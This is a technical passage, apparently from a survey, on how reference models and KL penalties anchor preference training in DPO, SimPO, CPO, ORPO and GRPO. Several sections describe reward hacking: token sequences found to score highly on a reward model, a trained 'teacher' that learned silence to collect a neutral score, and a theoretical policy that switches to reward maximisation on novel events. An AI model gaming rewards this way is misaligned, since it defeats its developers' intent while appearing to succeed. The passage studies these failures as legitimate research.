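The method had the same problem with nonsense on real text that a uniform reference has. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with the entropy bonus, its perplexity (roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among at each step) was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training with a KL penalty. The output did not read like human writing. The difference was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, whose perplexity was 7.15 with the entropy bonus and 5.48 with standard training. Xiao and colleagues call a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution impractical for text because there are so many possible responses. That objection also applies to their entropy bonus, because the two are equivalent.

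Their solution, conditional preference matching, applies the entropy bonus only to responses whose probability under the pretrained reference is at least some threshold α. All other responses get the ordinary KL penalty. This amounts to a KL penalty towards a hybrid set of weights:

$$w(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\ge\alpha\\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

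The weights are uniform over natural text and follow the pretrained model elsewhere. The argument against a pretrained reference therefore still relies on that reference to determine what counts as natural text.

The experiments used thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5. Hardly any response longer than a few tokens is that probable, so the threshold can only have made a difference if the training code applied it to individual tokens. In that case, a response made entirely of likely tokens has a weight of 1 at any length, and the weights favour long answers just as a reference that is uniform over responses does. The measured lengths fit this account. At β = 1, Llama-2-7B averaged 108 tokens after standard training and 254 with α at 0.3. With α at 0.1 it averaged 256 tokens at every β tested, which suggests that responses were hitting a length limit. The mismatch between the policy's preferences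 and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 with α at 0.3. Part of that improvement may reflect responses becoming equally long, if length differences made the reference so lopsided.

### When the reference outvotes the judges

A pretrained reference can also reverse a preference. Write δ for a policy's log-probability of the preferred response minus its log-probability of the other one, and $\Delta r$ for the reward gap between them. In this notation, the earlier rule for odds under the optimum becomes

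$$\delta^*=\delta_{\text{ref}}+\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

The optimal tuned policy ranks the preferred response first only if $\delta_{\text{ref}}>-\Delta r/\beta$, where $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's log-probability for the preferred response minus that for the other, and $\Delta r$ is the reward gap. With a reward gap of 1 and β at 0.1, the reference must favour the other response by a factor of less than about 22,000. It reaches that limit if the preferred response is ten tokens longer and both responses average a log-probability of −1 per token.

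Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods optimise equivalent objectives only if this condition holds for every pair in the data. Otherwise, they argue, RLHF still trades off reward against KL as intended, while DPO optimises only for improvement relative to the reference.

The equations support a narrower conclusion. If comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula and there are enough of them, the DPO loss for a pair is lowest when $\beta(\delta-\delta_{\text{ref}})=\Delta r$, which rearranges to the equation for $\delta^*$. DPO and RLHF therefore have the same optimum whether or not the condition holds, but if it doesn't hold, that optimum can't be expected to agree with the judges.

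The practical warning survives. Yang and colleagues describe a region in which a policy still ranks the wrong response first but does so less strongly than the reference. Its DPO loss is then below the starting value, so training appears to be working. Many pairs in the Mistral 7B run described earlier were in this position. Yang and colleagues add that weak gradients can trap a policy there. The gradient's weight starts at one half for every pair, however badly the reference ranks it, but it does shrink on the way out. If $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is −20 and β is 0.1, the weight has fallen to 0.12 by the time the two responses are equally likely. Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation, adds a constraint that pushes the optimum to rank the preferred response first. (It shares the initials CPO with the contrastive method of Xu and colleagues but is a different method.)

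A reference that is uniform over a finite set of responses avoids the problem because it makes $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ zero. The condition then reduces to $\Delta r>0$, which is true by definition for the response that judges prefer. This holds only if the reference is uniform over responses. If it is uniform over tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000, a preferred response that is one token longer has a $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ of −10.8, and the condition fails in the same example. Even with a reference that is uniform over responses, the reward model's mistakes and the large number of bad responses can still make the optimum worse.

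Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a limitation of DPO and similar losses under mild assumptions about the data. If these losses move a model closer to the judges' preferences on prompts where the reference is poor, they also move it away from those preferences on prompts where the reference was already ideal. This happens because the same β applies to every prompt.

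Suppose judges split 60–40 on each of two prompts, while the reference splits 60–40 on the first and 10–90 on the second. At β = 1, the optimum is 69–31 on the first prompt, because the reference already matches the judges' preference and training applies it again. On the second, the optimum is only 14–86. Lowering β to about 0.16 brings the second prompt to 60–40 but pushes the first to 95–5. With only two responses, a uniform reference at β = 1 would give 60–40 on both prompts. Hu and colleagues also show that as β approaches zero, DPO's optimum puts all its probability on the most preferred response instead of matching the judges' split.

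### Staying where the reward model is reliable

These objections assume that the reward is accurate for every response, or at least for the responses that matter. In practice, a reward model is reliable only on text like its training data. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes keeping the policy close to such text as the main purpose of the KL penalty.

The strength of this protection is easy to bound. Take any set of responses with total probability $q$ under the reference and $p$ under the policy. Sorting responses into two groups cannot increase the KL divergence, so

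$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\ \ge\ p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\ \ge\ p\log\frac{1}{q}-\log 2.$$

If the reference gives some kind of gibberish a total probability of $e^{-1000}$, a policy with a KL divergence of 10 from the reference can produce it at most 1.1% of the time. A uniform reference provides no such bound, because it already puts nearly all of its probability on gibberish.

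Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that would get high scores from Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary output from a Llama chat model. Its log-probability under that chat model was about −1,340, close to that of 133 tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 32,000. A policy that produced the sequence 1% of the time would add about 13 to its KL divergence from the chat model and gain only 0.02 in average reward. Under a reference that is uniform over tokens, the sequence would incur about the same penalty, but so would any fluent answer of that length, and the penalty would no longer steer the policy towards the fluent answer.

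### Coverage

Even a perfect reward is of no use in online training until the model happens to produce something good. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure how well a reference supports this search with a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between a response's probability under the optimal policy and under the reference:

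$$C=\max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

$C$ is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the reference to find a good one, so a lower value is better. With pass-or-fail rewards, if a share $A$ of the reference's output passes, the reference restricted to passing outputs has $C=1/A$, which is also the expected number of draws until the first pass.

Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm in their framework can avoid this requirement. In that framework, the algorithm learns about the model only by drawing samples, and the policy is a simple function of fixed features of each response. The algorithm must draw at least on the order of $C$ or $e^{1/(2\beta)}$ samples, whichever is smaller, unless it requests rewards for a sizeable fraction of all possible responses. This holds when there are enough features and rewards span a range of 1. The proof uses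 a problem with one good response hidden among many. The algorithm can search through the possible policies without guidance, which takes time exponential in the number of features, or it can sample from the reference until the good response appears. The bound concerns computation rather than the amount of reward data, since other algorithms need few reward labels even with poor coverage, but nobody knows how to run them efficiently.

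Under a uniform reference, coverage worsens exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens there are $V^H$ sequences of length $H$, and each has probability $V^{-H}$. If the target policy puts probability $p$ on a set of $g$ good responses, at least one of them must have probability $p/g$ or more, so

$$C\ \ge\ \frac{p\,V^{H}}{g}.$$

The number of good responses also grows with length, but much more slowly. If about three tokens make sense at each position, $g$ is about $3^H$. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each added token then makes coverage about 17,000 times worse. In the earlier example, with $10^{18}$ good answers among $10^{94}$ twenty-token strings, a policy that writes only good answers has a coverage coefficient of at least $10^{76}$.

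The optimum of the penalised objective has a coverage coefficient of at most $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the range of the reward. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this limit is about 22,000, which is small enough to make sampling practical even with a uniform reference. But the limit holds because the penalty keeps the optimum close to the reference. With the uniform reference, the optimum is useless as a target because it gives all good answers together a probability of about $10^{-72}$.

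Dymetman's formulas for pass-or-fail rewards give the β at which 90% of outputs pass. It is 0.23 if 10% of the reference's output passes, and 0.0056 if the reference is uniform over those twenty-token strings.

Even with a pretrained reference, the ratio between the target's and the reference's probability of a good answer can grow exponentially with the answer's length. If the target makes each token 5% more likely than the reference does, it makes a 200-token answer about 17,000 times more likely. Foster and colleagues show that exploring token by token can replace whole-response coverage with a per-token version, if a model of this kind can represent the optimal policy. Their theorems also assume that the reference in the penalty is the model that supplies the samples. But a developer who uses an entropy bonus can still start from an SFT model, whose first samples will be fluent whatever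 the penalty.

### Limits of the defence

The pretrained reference is only an imitation of people whose behaviour developers trust, so a policy can stay close to the reference without staying close to those people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) begins with a simple counterexample. Suppose people never take some action, but the imitation takes it one time in a million. A policy identical to the imitation has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the people.

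Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computer program that could have produced the demonstrations and gives more weight to shorter ones. Each program has a twin that behaves identically until some new event occurs, then maximises the reward. The twin needs only a little more code, say 20 bits, so its weight is at least $2^{-20}$ of the original's. The demonstrations can't distinguish the two programs, because the event never occurs in them. The imitator must therefore keep giving the switch some probability, and a policy that makes the switch has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats, however long it continues. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and this happens extremely slowly.

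The ideal imitator is not computable, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the base version of Mixtral, an open language model. The trained policy played a teacher and received reward when a simulated student's replies had a positive tone. They capped its KL divergence from the base model over the whole conversation. With a cap of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then fell silent too, and each empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which the base model also predicted more silence. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's conversations better than the trained teacher's 89% of the time at this cap, and 85% of the time at a cap of 10.

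Cohen and colleagues would keep the penalty but use a more cautious imitator as the reference. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it, and asks for help when those models disagree. Nobody has a practical way to build one. A uniform reference would be less cautious than even an ordinary imitator, because it rules out less.

Rare but enormous errors in the reward cause a different failure. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if rewards are heavy-tailed under the reference, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. For example, suppose a policy earns a reward of at least a million once in 100,000 responses, which raises its average by about 10. Its KL divergence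 is only about 0.0003 if the reference exceeds a reward of $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, but about 10 if that probability is $e^{-t}$. When the extreme rewards are errors, a policy in the heavy-tailed case can have a high average reward and a small KL divergence but be no better than the reference.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if reward errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit, provided quality has no upper bound. They doubt that errors are independent in practice. They also tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A reference that is uniform over tokens produces random tokens, so the result was clearer for the pretrained reference. Capping rewards prevents the catastrophic case with either reference.

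A reference can also be too confident, a problem that a uniform reference never has. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes experiments with references whose average action was reasonable, reaching 60% of the best possible performance. As the spread of actions around that average shrank towards zero, the KL terms and gradients exploded and training became unstable.

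A real model also cannot always reach the optimum that the reference selects. With pass-or-fail rewards and a small β, that optimum is close to the reference restricted to passing outputs. Dymetman argues that a model unable to represent this distribution will tend to collapse onto a few outputs. In a toy example, nine of 27 three-token sequences were valid, and the model could not represent the link between the first and last tokens that made a sequence valid. At β = 0.1, it put 97% of its probability on a single sequence.

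How much a pretrained reference helps may depend mainly on how good it is. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, studied models that find paths through a network, one node at a time. They assume that the model's choice depends only on the current node and the destination. Where training with a KL penalty of strength λ settles, every next node $k$ that keeps some probability satisfies

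$$q(k)\ \propto\ q_{\text{base}}(k)\,\exp\!\big(p(k)/\lambda\big),$$

where $p(k)$ is the chance that a path through $k$ turns out to be valid. Suppose one step always leads to a valid path and the only alternative never does. At λ = 0.5, a base model that chooses the right step half the time improves to 88%, while one that chooses it 1% of the time improves only to 7%. Wang and colleagues infer that the penalty helps when the base model is capable and hinders when it is weak. This is their interpretation of the formula, not part of the theorem, but it fits their experiments on a network of 100 nodes. Without the penalty, the model reached perfect training accuracy but ended up with one path for each pair of nodes. With the penalty, it kept more paths and made more mistakes.

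In a network that small, a uniform reference would do well. If 10 of the 100 nodes are valid next steps, the formula at λ = 0.1 gives them 99.96% of the probability, divided equally. With 10 valid tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000, the same λ gives them 82%, and 20 such choices in a row would all be valid at most 2% of the time.

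## What holds a model in place when the loss has no reference

With a uniform reference, the optimal chat policy would write mostly nonsense. Models trained with CPO and SimPO still write fluent text because they never come near that optimum. Offline training starts from a fluent model and changes it only through the responses in the dataset, so the model keeps much of what it had already learned.

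### A policy with one score per response

Suppose a policy has a separate score $s(y)$ for every response $y$ to a prompt and gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{s(y)}$. The log-probabilities of a preferred and a rejected response then differ by $s(y_w)-s(y_l)$, because the normalising sum cancels. The reference-free loss depends only on this difference, so each gradient step raises the preferred score, lowers the rejected one by the same amount and doesn't change the others.

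The table shows the effect of training that raises one score by 2 and lowers the other by 2, which opens a gap of 4 nats (units of natural logarithm). At β = 0.1, the loss is lowest at about this gap if 60% of judges prefer the first response.

| Response | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Rejected | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Fluent, not in the data | 0.19 | 0.06 |
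| Gibberish, not in the data | 0.01 | 0.003 |

The two responses outside the data lose probability only because the preferred one takes a larger share. The odds between the two are still 19 to 1. The entropy objective would make them equally likely if their rewards were equal, but nothing in the loss moves them toward equal probability.

The loss therefore has infinitely many minimisers. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give an example with three responses, two of which appear in the data. Any policy with the right odds between those two minimises their loss, whatever probability it gives the third. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that the constraints are almost always too few to make the optimum unique, so the KL term from which such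 losses are derived fails to keep the policy close to the reference.

Training ends at whichever minimiser it can reach from its starting point. In the one-score model, that policy is

$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{\Delta s(y)},$$

where $\Delta s$ is the change in score, which is zero for every response outside the data. This is the formula for a KL-penalised optimum with the starting model as the reference and $\beta\Delta s$ as the reward. The loss contains no reference, but the starting weights act as one.

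SimPO differs slightly because it divides each response's log-probability by its length, so the normalising sum cancels only when the two responses are equally long. When their lengths differ, training also changes the score of every other response in proportion to its probability, which is close to zero for any particular long response.

### What a pretrained reference adds

As before, δ and $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ are the gaps in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected response under the policy and the reference. The gradient of the DPO loss on one pair is

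$$-\beta\lambda\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big],\qquad \lambda=\sigma(\beta\delta_{\text{ref}}-\beta\delta).$$

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits this gradient into a part that raises the preferred response and a part that lowers the rejected one, both with the same weight, λ. The reference appears only in λ, so removing the reference, which sets $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ to zero, leaves the direction of the step unchanged. In the one-score model, responses outside the data therefore keep their starting odds under either loss.

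The weights can still differ enormously. In the earlier example of a preferred response of 200 tokens and a rejected one of 100, DPO starts with a weight of 0.5 and the reference-free loss with a weight of almost 1. If the shorter response were preferred instead, DPO would still start at 0.5, but the reference-free loss would start at 0.00005, so the pair would have almost no effect at first. Over a whole batch, such differences change the average direction of training.

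The reference also changes the gap at which training settles. The shift equals $\delta_{\text{ref}}$, which is −100 nats for the pair with the longer winner. If judges prefer that winner 3 to 1, the reference-free loss is lowest at a gap of 11 nats, while the DPO loss is lowest at −89 nats, where the rejected response is still far more likely than the winner.

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, describe the reference as a "data weight adjuster" that raises the weight of pairs it ranks correctly and lowers the weight of pairs it ranks wrongly. In a normal DPO run, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, which they consider an inefficient use of the data. They instead train once with DPO or SimPO, then run DPO from the original model with the trained model as the reference. If the first run produced a gap of 20 nats on one pair and −10 on another, and the original model has no gap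 on either, the second run starts with weights of 0.88 and 0.27.

Pan and colleagues report better results on chat benchmarks with this method, which uses a reference other than the model that training starts from. By the formula for the optimum, responses outside the data should then have the same odds as under the new reference. In the one-score model, they keep the odds they had under the starting model, because DPO never computes the new reference's probabilities for them.

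### When one response always wins

The gap in the table is finite because some judges disagreed. If one response wins every comparison, the loss on the pair keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. A reference doesn't prevent this, since it only shifts the curve by a fixed amount. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that in this case the optimal DPO policy gives the losing response zero probability, no matter how large the KL coefficient is.

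Unanimous data are common even when opinion is divided. If 80% of judges prefer a response, it will win three out of three independent comparisons about half the time, and a pair with only one recorded comparison is always unanimous. In an experiment with three possible responses, A, B and C, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a policy on one comparison of each pair, with A beating B and C, and B beating C. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put all the probability on A at every KL coefficient they tried.

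They also report that DPO drives a response's probability to zero if it never wins, but this can happen only if the response loses at least one comparison. The dataset they print for that experiment compares only A with B, with each winning once, so the loss has no term that could move C's score.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' alternative to DPO, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets a finite target for the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses, and penalises the squared distance from it. With KL coefficient τ, the policy's gap should exceed the reference's by $1/(2\tau)$, or 5 nats at τ = 0.1. In their example with two responses and a uniform reference, IPO gives a response that always wins a probability of 62% at τ = 1, while DPO gives it 100%. The finite target restrains the policy here, since a uniform reference contains no information about either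 response. They think RLHF is similarly protected in practice, because reward models never fit unanimous preferences perfectly and so give finite rewards.

Unbounded gaps grow slowly because the weight on a pair falls as its gap widens. Without a reference, the weight at β = 0.1 is 0.40 when the gap is 4 nats and 0.018 when it is 40. Under plain gradient descent in the one-score model, each further 23 nats takes about ten times as many steps. The final gap therefore depends on when the developer stops training, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a way to limit this overfitting. Meng and colleagues tried one, two and three passes through the data and found that one generally worked best, with or without a reference.

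### Responses that share parameters

A neural network has no separate score for each response. All responses depend on the same weights, so a step on one pair also affects responses outside the data. For a small step of size η, the change in any response's log-probability is approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(y)\approx\eta\beta\lambda\;\nabla\log\pi(y)\cdot\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big].$$

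Training makes a response more likely if the changes to the model that would raise its probability resemble those that favour the preferred response over the rejected one. The odds between unseen responses can therefore move from their starting values, and the loss does nothing to prevent this.

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the preferred responses in a dialogue dataset. The log-probability of the rejected responses rose as well. If the model had a separate score for each response, training on the preferred responses would have made the rejected ones less probable.

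Sharing parameters can also lower the probability of preferred responses. In the one-score model, a step on a pair always makes the preferred response more likely, so the common finding that both responses lose probability during DPO must come from shared parameters. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs a case in which the limited set of policies available to DPO causes it to overestimate how good responses outside the data are, and those responses gain probability at the expense of the preferred ones. The loss in this case includes a pretrained reference, so including one does not always prevent this drift.

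### Small steps and broad data

Meng and colleagues offer three reasons why SimPO stays near its starting model without a KL penalty: a small learning rate, preference data covering many domains and tasks, and language models' general ability to learn new things without forgetting old ones. The third reason restates the observation more than it explains it. The other two are practical choices, though the paper does not test them separately.

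The learning rates were small. For the two models that Meng and colleagues fine-tuned from base versions, the rate in preference training was 33 and 67 times lower than in SFT. Çağatan and Akgün tested the effect of the learning rate by training Pythia 1B, a small open model, to summarise posts with SimPO. At a rate of $10^{-6}$, which works well for DPO, every run overoptimised whatever the target margin, and the log-probabilities of responses fell drastically. At $2\times10^{-7}$, SimPO performed much better. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that the learning rate "can act as an anchor". It limits how far a model moves but not in which direction, so it is a weaker anchor than a penalty that distinguishes fluent text from noise. They also cite a published configuration for Llama 3 in which SimPO's rate is higher than DPO's, so SimPO does not always need the lower rate.

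Xu and colleagues limited changes to their translation model in another way when they trained it with CPO. They used low-rank adaptation, freezing the original 13 billion weights and training only 12 million added ones, and made a single pass through the data. Low-rank adaptation limits the changes that training can make to the model, whatever the loss.

Broader data weakens the starting model's influence on the responses it covers. In the one-score model, adding a comparison between the fluent unseen response and the gibberish would replace their starting odds with odds set by the judges' preferences. In a network, broader data can still prevent damage, because a change that improves answers in one domain but spoils them in another raises the loss on pairs from the second domain. It protects only against the kinds of failure that appear among the rejected responses, and few datasets include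 random strings, since most rejected responses are fluent.

### The supervised term in CPO and ORPO

CPO and ORPO also include a term that directly raises the log-probability of the preferred response. Xu and colleagues derive it by requiring the KL divergence from the ideal policy $\pi_w$ to the trained policy to stay below a small constant, where $\pi_w$ matches the distribution of preferred responses. Since $\pi_w$ is fixed, meeting this constraint amounts to ordinary supervised training on the preferred responses. The term therefore ties the model to those responses rather than to its starting point.

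Hong and colleagues use the same idea in odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). Let $P(y)$ be the geometric mean of the probabilities of a response's tokens, and let its odds be $P(y)/(1-P(y))$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(y_w)-\lambda_{\text{OR}}\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right)\right].$$

For their larger models, Hong and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{OR}}$ between 0.1 and 0.25, so the supervised term dominates the loss. They apply this loss to a pretrained model with no earlier SFT stage. The starting weights contain general knowledge of text but little about how to answer a user, so the model has to learn that from the supervised term.

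The supervised term keeps the preferred response from losing probability, which a pairwise loss allows. It is less effective at preserving the rest of the distribution. If training in the four-response example used only the supervised term and stopped when the preferred response reached 0.92, the fluent unseen response would be at about 0.03 and the gibberish at 0.003. The odds between them would have fallen from 19:1 to about 10:1, because the term lowers each of the other responses' scores in proportion to its probability. In a network, the shared parameters probably compensate, as they did when the rejected responses rose in the OPT-350M run.

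Some evidence suggests that the supervised term helps models keep old skills. In three of the four settings that Meng and colleagues tested, CPO and ORPO preserved much more accuracy on school maths problems than DPO and SimPO. The researchers attribute ORPO's result to its supervised term, although the methods also differ in other ways.

### Whether SimPO's margin replaces the reference

SimPO has no supervised term, but it has the target margin γ, which Çağatan and Akgün regard as a substitute for the reference's own margin, $\delta_{\text{ref}}$. To test this, they recorded the average $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ in each batch while training Pythia 1B with DPO. Because the averages stayed within a fairly narrow range, they infer that a reference in offline training may mainly supply a bounded margin rather than strongly control the distribution.

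That conclusion fits the gradient, which depends on the reference only through $\delta_{\text{ref}}$. The measurement is weaker support for replacing $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ with a constant, because averaging hides variation between pairs. In a batch of 64 independent pairs, the standard deviation of the average is only an eighth of that of a single pair.

SimPO weights each pair by $\sigma(\gamma-g)$, where $g$ is β times the gap in average log-probability, so a larger γ strengthens the update at any given gap rather than slowing training down. Meng and colleagues found that raising γ lowered the log-probability of preferred responses and eventually made the output worse. In the Pythia runs at the higher learning rate, larger margins also worsened the overoptimisation. A moderate γ may improve what the model learns from each pair, but it does not keep the model near its starting point.

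### How far SimPO moves

Meng and colleagues measured the KL divergence between SimPO models and their starting model on the preferred responses from held-out pairs. They call it "reasonably small" but don't say what would count as large. Raising β reduced the divergence for both SimPO and DPO, more sharply for DPO at high β. In the same setting, with an SFT version of Mistral 7B, a smaller β gave better chat results despite the larger divergence. They suspect staying close to a weak reference has little benefit.

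Because the measurement covers responses from the dataset, not text that the trained models generated, it could miss drift into unusual output, which an online KL penalty is meant to catch. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse in well-tuned runs but warn that a SimPO model could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates. Pan and colleagues cite this work when they describe SimPO as less robust than DPO.

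Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) report less reassuring results in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small chat model, to answer science questions. SimPO moved it about as far from its starting point as supervised fine-tuning did, and much further than online methods that reached the same accuracy. The SimPO loss printed in their paper does not divide by length, and their incorrect answers came from an external model, whereas Meng and colleagues had their instruction-tuned models generate both responses in each pair. Data closer to what a model already writes may require less movement, which would help explain the difference.

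### Why online training tends to stay close

In online training, a model can learn only from responses it already produces. A string with probability $10^{-300}$ will never appear in a sample, so training cannot reward it directly, even if the reward model would give it a perfect score. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that sampling from the model itself keeps it near its starting point without any KL penalty.

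The Qwen model was trained on maths, science questions and tool use, and a robot control model on picking up objects. The online method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. GRPO hardly changed performance on earlier tasks, whereas supervised fine-tuning to the same new-task accuracy reduced it substantially.

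The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 71% of the variation among the language models and 96% (the figure Lambert quotes) in a small image classifier. In the classifier, the size of the weight changes explained at most 58%, so a low learning rate may be only an indirect way to prevent forgetting.

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, online methods train on the model's own responses and usually lower the probability of bad ones. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions to separate the effects of these two differences.

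| Method | Source of responses | Lowers incorrect responses | Movement from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model itself | Yes | Small |
| Training on the model's own correct answers | The model itself | No | Small |
| SimPO | Outside data | Yes | Large |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Outside data | No | Large |

The source of the responses determined how much training preserved. In the image classifier, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise KL divergence preserved even more than online training did, so a fixed dataset can also keep a model close to where it started if its responses suit that model.

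To support their explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that when rewards are 0 or 1 and the available policies form a convex set, online training converges, under some further conditions, to the successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. The proof treats training as repeatedly discarding failed responses and refitting the policy to the rest. If the preferred response and the fluent unseen response in the earlier example both succeed and the other two fail, discarding the failures leaves the successful responses with probabilities of 0.68 and 0.32, in the same proportion as before training. Dymetman reached the same kind of distribution by letting a KL penalty shrink towards zero.

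Ordinary gradient steps need not preserve those proportions. In the one-score model, unpenalised gradient ascent on expected reward changes each score in proportion to the response's current probability, so the more common of two successful responses gains faster. By the time 98% of samples succeed, the two responses have probabilities of about 0.87 and 0.11, and their ratio has grown from 2:1 to 8:1. This agrees with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose path-finding models kept only one route between each pair of nodes when trained without a penalty. Online sampling protects a model against responses it almost never produces, but the model can still lose good responses that are merely less common.

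The theorem also assumes that all successful responses receive the same reward. A learned reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so there may be only one policy that maximises its reward. In that case, closeness to the starting model plays no part in selecting the policy. Çağatan and Akgün used a learned reward model in their online experiments, where training with an entropy bonus was often unstable.

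## Offline experiments with and without a pretrained reference

A model trained without a reference starts out fluent and usually stays fluent, so researchers have to look for subtler effects than gibberish. The best-controlled comparisons date from 2024 and used models of around 7 billion parameters. Those models are weak by today's standards, but the comparisons are still useful because researchers changed the loss while keeping the model and data fixed. In 2025 and 2026, researchers made similar comparisons on other small models and proposed new losses.

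### How AlpacaEval 2 scores a model

Most of the scores below come from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answer to each of 805 prompts against an answer GPT-4 Turbo wrote. The raw score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, so researchers usually report a length-controlled score, which removes the estimated effect of length on the judge. Scores here are length-controlled unless described as raw.

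Meng and colleagues report standard deviations of about one point for their raw scores, so a difference of a point or two may be due to chance, even before accounting for variation between training runs. Liu and colleagues cite a rank correlation of 0.98 between length-controlled scores and Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers. That correlation covers chat models of very different ability, so it is weaker evidence that the scores can reliably rank two versions of the same 7B model.

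The benchmark also cannot detect a loss of variety. A policy that always gives the same good answer scores as well as one that spreads its probability over many good answers, even though an entropy bonus should mainly protect variety.

### DPO against the plain reference-free loss

Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using the SFT version of Mistral 7B described earlier. Their data came from UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 prompts for which GPT-4 had scored four answers from different language models. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred response, and a random one of the other three became the rejected response. GPT-4 also provided the test scores, so the benchmark partly measures how well a model has learned GPT-4's preferences.

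They trained the model with three losses: DPO, DPO without its reference terms, and a variant whose reference is the SFT model's probability for the response, computed without the prompt. The table shows the best result for each loss. Lengths are apparently in tokens. Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the policy assigns the preferred response a higher probability.

| Loss | Score | Average length | Ranking accuracy | Best β |
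|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 7.57 | 205 | 43.5% | – |
| DPO | 16.25 | 359 | 60.5% | 0.01 |
| DPO without reference terms | 12.84 | 745 | 69.7% | 100 |
| Reference that ignores the prompt | 13.63 | 389 | 60.2% | 0.01 |

The reference-free loss improved on the SFT model but scored 3.4 points below DPO, with answers about twice as long. The text was still coherent. When asked for a recipe for canjeero, a Somali flatbread, the model wrote a usable recipe and then added a list of toppings, six suggested combinations and a note on serving. Liu and colleagues call this output overly verbose. (The DPO model's shorter recipe wrongly gave "Cannoli" as another name for the bread.)

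The reference-free loss worked best at β = 100. At this setting, a reward gap of 1 changes the odds between two responses by only 1%, so the optimum of the corresponding entropy objective is almost uniform over all strings, and its samples would be nearly pure noise. The trained model still wrote recipes, so it cannot have come near that optimum.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a large β works because higher entropy helps prevent degeneration. A simpler explanation is the form of the loss. At β = 100, a pair's weight in training falls to a tenth of its maximum once the preferred response leads by 0.02 nats, while at β = 0.01 the lead has to reach 220 nats. Training with the high setting therefore updates the model on pairs it ranks wrongly and almost stops once the order is right, which limits how far the model moves.

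Ranking more pairs correctly did not produce better answers. DPO with β at 0.005 ranked 70.4% of pairs correctly and scored 12.36, close to the reference-free loss on both measures. With β at 0.01, DPO ranked ten percentage points fewer pairs correctly but scored almost four points higher. To rank longer preferred responses first by total probability, a model has to inflate the probability of long text, which seems to harm its answers more than the better ranking helps them.

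The reference that ignores the prompt contains information about fluent text but none about which text answers the question. It kept answers nearly as short as DPO did, so most of the control over length does not depend on the prompt. It scored within a point of the reference-free loss, a difference too small to show which is better.

### The end token and the effect of a small β

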